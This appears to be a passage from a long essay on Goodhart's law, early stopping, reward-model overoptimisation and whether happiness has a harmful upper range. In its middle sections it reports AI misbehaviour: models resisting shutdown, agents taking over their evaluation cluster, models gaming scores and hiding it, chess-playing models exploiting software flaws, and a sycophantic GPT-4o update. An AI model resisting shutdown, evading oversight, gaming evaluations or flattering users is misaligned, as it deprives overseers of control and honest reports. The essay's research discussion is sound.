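The procedure needs little information, but it also guarantees little. True value may fall at the first step, leaving people worse off than when they started. They may also stop too early. If a new hospital system causes extra deaths in its first year while staff learn to use it, and prevents many more later, people following a strict version of the rule would abandon it after a year. Neth claims only that the procedure stops people from continuing to optimise while things get worse, not that it finds the best outcome.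 He notes that other researchers have suggested a similar strategy, early stopping, for training AI systems.

When much of true value is difficult to measure, it can be hard to tell even whether it is rising or falling. People also have to work out what caused any change. A war or an epidemic could make life worse while a policy was helping, and Neth's model omits such outside causes. The ACCORD researchers could attribute the extra deaths to intensive treatment because they had a comparison group of similar patients. A government that raised everyone's happiness at once would have no such group.

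### Whether harm shows in time

Suppose people raise a bound by 5% at a time, and harm becomes visible three steps after it begins. By then the bound is 1.05³ = 1.158 times its level when the harm began, an overshoot of about 16%. The figures below show the loss from different delays on the curve with a turning point, where true value peaks at 25.

| Size of each step | Delay before harm shows | Overshoot | True value when people stop |
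|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 step | 5% | 24.9 |
| 5% | 3 steps | 16% | 24.4 |
| 5% | 10 steps | 63% | 15.1 |
| 10% | 3 steps | 33% | 22.3 |
| 10% | 10 steps | 159% | −38.5 |

An overshoot of 16% does little harm here because the curve bends gently near its peak. The same overshoot could do great harm if conditions changed suddenly at some threshold, because even the first step past that threshold might be disastrous.

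People could avoid most of the overshoot by waiting after each step for as long as harm takes to appear. But they may not know how long that is, and waiting delays any benefit. Doubling a level in 5% steps takes about 14 steps, or about 140 years if each step needs a ten-year wait.

Smaller steps reduce the overshoot but make harm harder to detect. Suppose a step lowers people's ratings of their lives by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If halving the step also halves the fall, the trial needs about 2,000 people in each group.

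In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim advises people to check results externally before optimising further, especially in unfamiliar situations. He also warns that some harms become obvious only after long delays. A commenter on the essay imagines someone asking an AI system for a glass of water. The system distinguishes ordinary water from heavy water and includes equal amounts of each. The person doesn't know the difference, and the effects take months to appear, so asking for feedback after each glass might not catch the mistake.

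### Whether people can undo the change

Stopping helps only if the damage so far is tolerable. The ACCORD researchers stopped the intensive treatment, but patients had already died. Because they had tested it in a trial, the harm at least did not extend to everyone with diabetes.

Trials are the obvious way to raise a bound, but they can miss effects that appear only when everyone changes. A trial of a thousand permanently blissful volunteers could go well because their neighbours still worried about food supplies and disease. If the whole population stopped worrying, a coming famine might go unnoticed.

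Small steps don't remove the danger of permanent mistakes. If each step carries a 1% chance of irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 14 steps is about 13%. Dividing the same rise into smaller steps reduces the total risk only if each step becomes correspondingly safer or people learn enough along the way to turn back.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) rejects this kind of trial and error for general-purpose AI. It argues that people need a principled limit on how far these systems optimise, because nobody can know in advance where further optimisation will start to do harm, and people could not recover from losing control of such a system. This is a good reason to fix a bound in advance where mistakes would be permanent, but not on something like the dose of an antidepressant, which people can stop taking.

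Researchers disagree about which category AI development belongs to. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, expects safeguards to improve step by step as the models do. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher, thinks people can fail many times and learn from their mistakes, because no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Yudkowsky fears there won't be enough time for that. If Garriga-Alonso is wrong about the decisive advantage, one failure could end the trial and error.

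### Who decides that things are going well

People made blissful by a treatment may sincerely approve of it. Some patients with brain electrodes have asked for more stimulation. If a drug raises people's mood and makes them less critical, each group of volunteers may recommend the next increase more warmly than the last group did. The bound would then keep rising on evidence that the drug itself produced.

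People who haven't taken the drug could judge instead. They can check whether the volunteers still work, look after their children and notice bad news. But they don't know what the new state feels like, and may reject it only because they are used to their own. Another option is to ask the volunteers after the drug wears off. They would then have experienced both states, though this wouldn't work for a permanent genetic change, and a craving for the drug might still influence their answers.

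The judges should also be free to change their opinions over time. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong connects the statement that "all men are created equal" fairly directly to votes for women. People in 1776 might have called that a corruption of the idea, but most people today think it was an improvement. How the judges change their minds matters, because argument and experience can improve someone's judgement, whereas a drug that directly produces approval removes the reason for asking them.

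An AI system could influence its judges. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He also discusses an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. A good result is no reason to raise a system's upper bound if the system can alter the evaluation.

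### Whether the system will stop

Chill optimization assumes that people can switch an AI system off when they see things getting worse. Neth notes that some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, although it's unclear how much of this was role-play. He still thinks it may be easier to make a system accept being switched off than to write the best measure for every situation. Institutions can also be hard to stop, because a government may have legal reasons to keep pursuing a target that has started to do harm.

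A system that optimizes only its measure has an incentive to prevent the stop, because stopping would leave the measure lower than it could be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* adds that capable systems have an incentive to get around oversight before anyone tries to use it. The system might therefore behave well at every low bound and resist only once it is strong enough to succeed.

Armstrong regards willingness to accept correction as another concept that designers have to extrapolate, here from ordinary examples of well-intentioned human assistants. Those examples come from assistants whose employers could easily dismiss them. A system that its operators could no longer force to stop would be outside that tested range, so a record of obedient shutdowns at lower levels of capability would be weak evidence that it would still comply.

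## When pushing a measure makes things worse: theorems and training experiments

If people can't rely on stopping a system in time, it matters how often they would need to stop it. Garrabrant's disc and Armstrong's bananas show that strong optimisation can ruin a sound measure, but Garrabrant and Armstrong chose those examples to make that point. Other researchers have looked for general conditions under which this happens, or have trained AI systems to see how often it does.

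### Features the measure leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the world as a list of features that all draw on the same limited resources. More of any feature is better, and each has a lowest possible level. They prove that if a system maximises a measure covering only some of the features, and the world settles into a final state, every feature the measure leaves out ends up at its lowest level.

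For the proof, suppose a city's measure counts hospitals but not parks. If any park is left, the system can raise the measure by selling a corner of it and spending the money on a hospital. The measure therefore reaches its maximum only when no park is left, however much people like parks and however little the last corner adds to a hospital.

The theorem depends on that exchange being possible. A park on land that nobody could sell would survive, as would the apples in the earlier example where bananas grew only on swampland. The theorem also describes only the end point, not how long the system takes to get there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call their result unsurprising and note that the final state may even be the best one available, as it would be if parks were worth very little.

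Neth works through a case with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y. Neither good can fall below 0, and resources limit them to

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

so each further unit of a good costs twice as much as the one before. The best affordable state has about 3.32 units of each, with a true value of 6.64. A system that measures only happiness ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a true value of 4.25.

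Whether this is a loss depends on where people start. True value falls from 6 to 4.25 if they start at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if they start at (2, 2). The table shows one possible route from (3, 3), in which the system uses up spare resources before taking any from beauty.

| Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
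| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Happiness can first rise by 0.58 without any loss of beauty. After that, giving up one unit of beauty adds 0.42 of happiness, the next unit adds 0.17, and the last adds only 0.08. A system that started from (2, 2) and took the same approach would pass through (4, 2), where true value is 6, before true value fell to 4.25. So even when full maximisation is better than doing nothing, stopping earlier can be much better.

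### When the loss is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that guarantees harm, which Neth calls Compactness. For every level of true value, the states that the available resources allow and that are at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. This means that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without eventually running out of resources or falling below that level. Under this condition, maximising an incomplete measure can push true value as low as you like, provided that a feature the measure omits can fall far enough. If beauty could drop to −100 in Neth's example, the system would give up those 100 units to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and true value would end near −96.

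They illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The website starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. In the simulation, optimising any two of the quantities raised total value at first, then pushed it below its starting level.

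Neth's first objection to Compactness is that it doesn't settle whether harm will occur, because that depends on how far the unmentioned features can fall. His own example meets the condition, yet people who start at (2, 2) end up slightly better off because beauty stops at 0. His second objection is that Compactness excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. He replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The condition then fails, although maximising happiness still leads to the same poor outcome.

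He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best feasible state, at least one feature omitted from the measure is above its lowest level. Maximising the measure then cannot give the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance is stricter, requiring that some omitted feature is now above its lowest level and that every feasible state with that feature at its lowest is worse than the present one. Fully maximising the measure is then certain to leave people worse off than they are now.

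In the example, the best state without any beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4. It also holds at (2.2, 2.2), which is worth 4.4, even though the same resources could provide 6.64. Someone can therefore accept Actual Balance and still think the present is very far from ideal.

This helps with the reversal test, in which Bostrom and Ord ask anyone who defends a present level why both more and less would be worse. A person who relies on Actual Balance only has to believe that the present is better than a world that has completely lost something important, not that a change in either direction would be worse. This is easy to accept about freedom in most societies, but harder to accept about people who have already lost the thing in question. A prisoner in constant pain has little freedom left to lose, so relieving the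 pain may be an improvement even if the system considers nothing else.

Actual Balance doesn't show where the decline begins. True value might rise for a long time before it falls, or fall from the first step. Actual Balance therefore justifies stopping somewhere before the maximum, but not setting a bound near present levels.

Neth also considers how much value it would be worth giving up to find a better measure. Maximising happiness yields about 2.4 units less true value than the best state (6.64 − 4.25), so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.4 units to discover and maximise true value instead. Someone at (2, 2) who compared the outcome of maximising happiness only with the present would see a gain of 0.25 and might never look for a better measure.

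### Protecting what the measure omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies, neither of which puts an upper bound on the measure. The first is to hold every unmentioned feature at its present level. In Neth's example, this would keep beauty at 3 and let happiness rise to 3.58, giving a true value of 6.58, which is very close to the best possible. However, the system would have to preserve a long list of things that nobody had written down.

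The second remedy is to replace the measure regularly, so that it covers the features that currently add the most value for the resources they use. True value then keeps rising for a while, as long as the system changes the world slowly and doesn't waste anything. The condition about waste is essential because a wasteful system might destroy a great deal of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness. The only guaranteed way to prevent such harm is to switch the system off immediately, which gains nothing.

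Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the remedies. If people always choose the features that add the most and the least value for their resources, and everything else stays constant, the world eventually reaches its best state. Neth replies that people would have to know how much every feature matters at every stage. People use an incomplete measure because they don't know this.

### Errors in the measure

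Very high scores also tend to include lucky errors, as in regressional Goodhart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this with the formula

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is true value and ξ is the error. They ask what happens to G among the options with the highest M, and find that it depends largely on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. In a normal distribution they become rare very quickly. In a power law they become rare slowly, as with personal wealth, where a few people have thousands of times as much as most others.

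If the true value G and the error are both normally distributed and unrelated, the average G of the selected options keeps rising as selection gets stricter. If G lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail than the normal distribution, average G rises and then levels off. If the errors follow a power law, average G rises, then falls back to 0.5, the average for options chosen at random.

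G falls even though the errors are independent of it. Suppose an option must score at least 10 to pass. An option with G = 1 needs an error of at least 9, while one with G = 0 needs an error of at least 10. If the errors follow a certain power law, the worse option is 73% as likely to pass as the better one. With a pass mark of 1,000, it is 99.7% as likely to pass, so selection hardly distinguishes between them and the earlier gain disappears.

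The highest scores can be misleading even among the options that pass. Under this power law, errors above a given size average 1.5 times that size. With a pass mark of 10, passing options with G = 0 therefore score 15 on average, while those with G = 1 score 14.5.

A strong correlation in ordinary data offers little protection against such errors. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, when the measure and true value have a correlation of 0.99, it is already risky to select fewer than the top 14% of options. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. But when true value also has a fairly heavy tail, the harm may not begin until selection is much stricter. In one of their examples, it appears only when selection is stricter than about one option in four million.

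In all these cases, as with Garrabrant's disc, the worst result is no worse on average than a random choice, so unrelated errors can't explain outcomes as bad as wireheading or confinement. Results can be worse than random when errors are larger for worse options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same spread at every level of G, but has a thicker tail where G is lower. As selection gets stricter, the average G of the selected options falls without limit.

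*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a milder example. G has an average of 1 and cannot fall below 0, and large errors are more common where G is low. With one choice of constants, a pass mark of 100 leaves the selected options with an average G of about 0.0001. If the errors have a lighter tail, the average at the same pass mark is even lower, about 0.000001. The danger therefore depends on which options have the large errors as well as on how heavy the tail is.

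Happiness surveys might contain such errors. If people in the most oppressive countries are too frightened to complain, a ranking by reported happiness could place some of the worst countries to live in near the top. Ignoring scores that look too good to be true would help only because they are more likely to be false, and real happiness could still be good at any level.

| True value | Errors | True value of the selected options |
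|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, with less spread than true value | keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail, unrelated to true value | keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential, unrelated to true value | rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law, unrelated to true value | rises, then falls back to the average of a random choice |
| Exponential, never below 0 | Power law, larger where true value is low | ends near 0 |

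In the normal case, the correlation between the measure and true value shrinks towards zero among the top options, even though true value keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. A regulator who saw only that the correlation had disappeared might stop a process that was still doing good.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes from these results that harm is the plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow in any of the many directions that a measure doesn't cover. It suggests stopping training early or limiting system complexity. It also acknowledges that the relevant tails are unknown and that the proofs cover only particular distributions. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tails are the harmful kind.

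### Trade-offs, noise and changes of regime

These theorems describe different failures. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and in Neth's, there are no errors and the formula for true value never changes. People lose beauty because the system uses the resources for something else. The results with unrelated errors involve noise but no scarcity. The results with related errors allow for worse outcomes, but they rest on an unexplained assumption that bad options have large errors.

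None of this directly covers a change of regime, where the link between the measure and true value is different at high levels. The closest is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a content recommendation system. A user tells the system whether they want more or less of something, but their stated preference drifts towards what they have already seen. The measure is based on the assumption that this drift is weak, when it is strong.

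El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 random versions of the system, across which the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on true satisfaction, while another version reached 56,539 on true satisfaction. They don't regard this as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it does show how a system can break the link between the measure and true satisfaction, because using the system changes the person whose answers the measure relies on.

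### Reward models and the curve with a peak

The theorems don't show how common the problem is in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in language models of the GPT-3 family, which are now mainly of historical interest. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then optimise a language model to score well on it. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They used the smaller models' scores as the measure to optimise and treated the large model's score as the "true" one.

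They optimised the measure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest measure wins. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers. With both methods, the true score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it closely followed the formula

d(α − βd)

where d is the distance between the optimised answers and the model's original behaviour, α is the initial rate of gain, and β reflects how quickly the harm builds up. Technically, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. The formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 1/100, it is the earlier curve with a turning point, x − x²/100.

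The next table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for illustration, to show how much searching it takes to overshoot.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

With these numbers, going from 148 answers to 1,000 lowers the true score only a little, but searching through 24 million erases the entire gain from the first 148. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000, and the predictions matched the results well. So people can sometimes forecast a peak from milder tests, provided they have a true score to compare with the measure.

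For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting formula was d(α − β log d), which falls more slowly after its peak. A distance that is safe for one method may therefore be wasteful or dangerous for the other. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A penalty for moving away from the original model affected the true score much as stopping early did.

Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart accounts for most of the decline. They give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better, which keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. They also calculate that training a new reward model k times during reinforcement learning would add βd log k to the final true score, if α and β stayed the same. This supports revising bounds as evidence comes in, but they did not test the calculation in an experiment.

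There are two reasons to read the curve cautiously. The "true" score came from another reward model, which could have shared some of the smaller models' mistakes and which people might have disagreed with. The horizontal axis shows how far optimisation has moved the system, not how much of a good thing people have, so a peak at d = 2 is evidence about how hard to search for high-scoring answers. It doesn't show that too much quality makes answers bad.

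### How often the drop appears, and what it costs to avoid it

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect in small simulated worlds, such as a grid that an agent must cross while avoiding a cliff, where they could calculate the results of any behaviour. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, mixed the two in different proportions to create measures of varying quality, and optimised each measure harder and harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below its peak.

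This share depends on the worlds and rewards sampled, so it doesn't estimate how often happiness or safety policies would fail. The experiments do count against the idea that optimising an imperfect measure always ends in a decline, because in about four-fifths of them the true reward was highest when optimisation was strongest.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues explain the drop in true reward with geometry. They represent an agent's possible behaviours as points in a many-sided solid, and each reward as a direction. Inside the solid, the agent can move straight in the measure's direction, which also raises the true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Eventually the agent reaches a wall and has to move along it. If the wall turns its path 70 degrees away from the measure, and the true reward points 30 degrees from the measure on the opposite side, then the path is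 100 degrees from the true reward and every step lowers it.

Neth's example works similarly. Happiness increases without reducing beauty until resources run out. After that, the system can increase happiness further only by giving up some beauty.

This explanation leads to a rule for stopping early. Designers first estimate θ, the largest possible angle between the measure and the true reward. They stop when a step increases the measure by less than sin θ times what a step would add in open space. If θ is 30 degrees, they stop when the increase per step falls below half of what it would be in open space. The rule doesn't require observing the true reward directly, unlike chill optimization, which waits for signs that things are getting worse.

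The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. It has to protect against every true reward within the angle, and most of those would have kept rising. If the designers underestimate the angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

These figures give some idea of how much might be lost by setting a precautionary bound. A loss of 44% would be reasonable to avoid a catastrophe that couldn't be undone, but far too high for a health programme that people could cancel. Karwowski and colleagues recommend their method mainly for cases where avoiding the drop is essential.

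### Newer models and the approval of users

More recent evidence about language models mostly concerns gaming a score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes a 2025 experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues, who told models to beat a chess program. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the software to register a win after inferring that they couldn't win with legal moves. Neth cites a 2025 result from Chen and colleagues in which models gamed the scoring in coding and problem-solving tasks and concealed it. Both results fit Christiano's 2026 warning that models trained for high scores increasingly cheat.

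The problem persists in these models, which are far more capable than the ones Gao, Schulman and Hilton used. But the newer results don't show a curve with a peak. The chess models produced the score in a different way, like someone editing the answers to a happiness survey. A limit on the number of wins wouldn't have prevented this, because even a single win can be false.

OpenAI had problems in April 2025 with a measure that sounds much more clearly good, the approval of its users. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic: it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

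In an account published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on whether people liked the answers, and neither measured honest disagreement.

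OpenAI made several changes in the same update and published no results for different strengths of the new reward. Nobody outside the company can tell whether training for approval became harmful only past a certain point, or whether the rating signal was harmful even in a small dose. The episode is therefore better evidence about the effects of leaving something out of a measure than about the effects of optimizing a measure too hard.

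OpenAI withdrew the update, planned to test future models for sycophancy, and promised to let concerns about it block a release even when trials with users looked good. It did not set an upper bound on user approval. If a model earned higher ratings by giving more accurate and useful answers, there would be no reason to stop it.

### What carries over to happiness and safety

The models of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Neth assume that more happiness is always better if everything else stays the same, so their theorems can't show that happiness itself becomes harmful at high levels. All the harm in these models comes from losing other things people care about. The theorems do justify limiting how far a powerful system may pursue happiness, or safety, when its measure leaves out some of those other things and they compete for the same resources.

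Even then, an upper bound gives only partial protection. Suppose Neth's system may not raise happiness above 4. Reducing beauty below 2 would no longer improve its score, because it couldn't use the freed resources to increase happiness. But (4, 0) and (4, 2) score the same, so the system might still choose (4, 0), which has a true value of 4 instead of 6. A lower bound on beauty would prevent this, but only if someone had thought to specify one.

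The experiments mainly support limits on optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues found their peak by varying how far optimisation moved the model, and Karwowski and colleagues by varying how strongly they optimised the measure. Early stopping and quantilizers also limit optimisation pressure. Over a century, medicine, friendship and better work might make a country happier than any society on record, without anyone searching hard for high survey scores. The experiments give no reason for such a country to stop at a lower level.

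An automated system that chose among millions of policies for their effect on the same survey would be much closer to the experiments. There, a provisional bound on the score makes sense as a simple way to limit the search, even without evidence that happiness has a turning point. But it would be hard to decide where to set the bound. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had a second score to treat as the truth, and Karwowski and colleagues could calculate the true reward exactly. With happiness, people would have to rely on separate evidence, such as health, friendships, and the judgement of people the policies hadn't affected, and none of these is a complete account of how well someone's life is going.

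## Whether happiness itself has a harmful upper range

Many people already rate their lives as highly as a survey allows. *The Optimum Level of Well-Being* (Oishi, Diener and Lucas, 2007) analysed answers to the World Values Survey, which asked people in 96 countries and regions to rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 10. About 14% chose 10, so a top score is within the tested range for an individual. Nobody has observed a whole population at the top, or large numbers of people who reached it by a new method such as a drug or an electrode.

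No country's average happiness score comes close to the maximum. For the World Happiness Report, the polling company Gallup asks people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best, and averages the answers over three years. Guinness World Records' *Happiest country* lists the top scores in the March 2026 edition, which ranks 147 countries, as 7.764 for Finland, 7.540 for Iceland and 7.539 for Denmark. The lowest, according to Mappr, was Afghanistan's 1.446. An upper bound of 8 on the national average would not restrict any country today. Since people answer in whole steps, a country could average 9.5 only if at least half its people chose 10.

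The ladder also can't measure anything above its top step. If someone who had answered 10 became twice as happy, they would answer 10 again. Scientific American quotes the question as asking about the best possible life "for you", so the top step depends on what each person can imagine. A bound on the score therefore doesn't limit how good people at the top may feel. To find out whether great happiness does harm, researchers have to look at how people's lives go when they feel that way.

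### Pleasure from an electrode

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a brief electric current into certain parts of their brains. *Brain stimulation and reward* (1979), a review of the next 25 years of research, describes the effect as easy to reproduce in many brain areas and notes that animals, including humans, sometimes continue to the point of exhaustion. In an experiment Routtenberg and Lindy published in 1965, rats had one short session a day in which they could press for food or for current, and some chose the current and starved.

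A rat's lever presses show only how strongly it seeks the current, so this may not be a turning point for pleasure. Wanting something and liking it usually go together, but a smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes can still crave them. In 1991 Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein studied rats that ate more whenever a current reached the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger. Rats lick their lips at tastes they like and gape at tastes they dislike, so the researchers compared these reactions with the current on and off. The current didn't seem to make the rats like the taste any better. The starving rats that pressed the lever may have felt intense pleasure, or mainly an urge to press again.

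Unlike rats, human patients can say what they feel. The two patients in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* often pressed the button at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. A government that judged happiness by how eagerly people sought a treatment could mistake these patients' button-pressing for happiness, as it could with the rats.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a worse case. Surgeons had placed an electrode in the thalamus of a 48-year-old woman to relieve chronic pain, and she could adjust the current herself. She discovered that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. According to an excerpt from the case report in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she ran the device at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength, although this gave her episodes of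 abnormally fast heartbeat. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She also developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

Unlike the rats, she reported pleasure, so liking was probably part of the explanation. But *The Erotic Button*, an online retelling of the case, adds that she sometimes begged her family to take the device away, and that they later gave in and returned it. If so, she kept wanting the current even when she thought she would be better off without it. The damage to her life came from a craving that took up her whole day. A treatment that produced the same pleasure for a fixed hour might not have caused that damage.

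A patient in Germany asked for a higher setting on his brain stimulator and didn't get it. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells the case from a 2012 article by the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues. The patient, a 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When his stimulator needed a new battery, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety on a ten-point scale.

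| Voltage | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | roughly normal | roughly normal |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

The patient's anxiety returned somewhere between 4 and 5 volts. A survey that asked only about well-being might have missed this, because he still felt fantastic. The ratings don't show that a well-being of 10 was bad for him, since at 4 volts he was at 10 with no anxiety. However, he spent only part of one appointment at that setting, so nobody learned whether he could have worked, slept or kept his friends at that voltage.

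He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts. The next day he asked to go home "a little happier", and Synofzik refused, explaining that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall. The man made this request at 3 volts, after also experiencing 4, which makes it harder to attribute to the higher voltage altering his judgment. His memory of 4 volts may have left him with a craving, or he may have been right about what he preferred. He later stopped coming to his check-ups, and the doctors lost track of him. Synofzik and his colleagues saw nothing necessarily unethical about using stimulation to make people happier. They objected that nobody had shown a benefit, while the operation and equipment cost many tens of thousands of dollars.

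Specialists disagree about how often such treatment would lead to compulsion. The neurologist Helen Mayberg treats severe depression by stimulating a different area, and describes her work as bringing patients "from minus 10 to 0". She told Nautilus that stimulating the reward system will lead people to demand more and more current. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates that system in depressed patients, said he had never seen even mild mania in them. He said the worst reaction to too much current was tingling, as if from too much coffee. The risk of compulsion may therefore depend on where the electrode is and who controls the current.

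### Whether the happiest people do worse

Electrodes produce pleasure in a new way, so we may learn little from their effects about people who are very happy for ordinary reasons. Oishi, Diener and Lucas expected such people to do best in close relationships and slightly less happy people to do best at work, because a little dissatisfaction motivates people to study or look for a better job. They analyzed 118,519 World Values Survey responses collected between 1981 and 2000. The table gives the averages for men, and women's followed much the same pattern.

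| Satisfaction with life | Income, in tenths of the national range | Types of political action taken (0 to 5) | Types of volunteer work (0 to 15) | In a stable relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 68% |
| 6 | 4.65 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 67% |
| 8 | 5.37 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 73% |
| 9 | 5.58 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 76% |
| 10 | 4.88 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 76% |

The most satisfied men were as likely as any to have a stable relationship, and they did the most volunteer work, which Oishi and colleagues had not predicted. But their incomes were only about as high as those of men who rated their lives 6 or 7, and the men with the most education rated their lives 8.

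Income and education are not the same as true value. Someone who loves their life may turn down a promotion because they have no use for the extra money, and their lower income would not show that they are too happy. Ambition could also explain the pattern, if ambitious people earn more and are harder to satisfy. Some of the pattern may come from how people answer surveys. Men at the bottom of the scale reported nearly as much volunteer work as men at the top, possibly because people who choose extreme ratings also tick more boxes, or because the mix of countries differs between the two ends of the scale.

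Studies that follow people over time help show whether happiness came before outcomes such as income. Oishi and colleagues reanalysed one that asked students entering 25 mostly elite American colleges in 1976 how cheerful they were, then asked about their incomes 19 years later. Students who had placed themselves in the most cheerful tenth earned $62,681 on average. That was about 5% less than the $66,144 earned by the next group, who had called themselves above average, but about 15% more than the $54,318 earned by those who had placed themselves in the least cheerful tenth.

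The peak also varied with people's circumstances. The most cheerful tenth of students from affluent families later earned the most, while among students from poor families, those with above-average cheerfulness did. Oishi and colleagues suggest that cheerful people take more chances, which helps them in easy conditions, and that cheerfulness in harsh conditions may leave people content with too little. If they are right, a single upper bound on happiness would be wrong for most people it applied to, and the right level would rise as conditions improved.

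An Australian study found a similar but weaker result. People who were very satisfied at 18 had less education by 26 than a straight-line trend predicted. Their income at 33 was also below the trend, though chance could explain that difference. Their relationships at 33 were longer than those of slightly less satisfied people. In a smaller study, 193 students at the University of Illinois recorded their moods for about seven weeks. The happiest 25 had slightly lower grades than the next-happiest group (3.8 against 4.1, where 5 is an A) but rated themselves higher for close friendships.

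Lower grades and incomes are mild harms. The most worrying finding in Oishi and colleagues' review comes from a long-running American study of gifted children, in which those at the 75th percentile of cheerfulness at age 10 or 11 were about 21% more likely to die at any given time than those at the 25th. The more cheerful children also drank and smoked more as adults and had riskier hobbies. But in studies of nuns, psychologists and many other groups, more positive people lived longer. The 75th percentile is also well within the ordinary range, so the finding would not support a limit that applied only to extreme happiness.

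Laboratory experiments come closer to testing cause and effect. When researchers put participants in a good mood, the participants did worse on logic puzzles and relied more on stereotypes when judging others. These mood changes were brief, and Oishi and colleagues warn against assuming that people who are happy all the time make the same mistakes. They also write that they are not claiming it is bad to be very happy.

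### Telling a peak from a plateau

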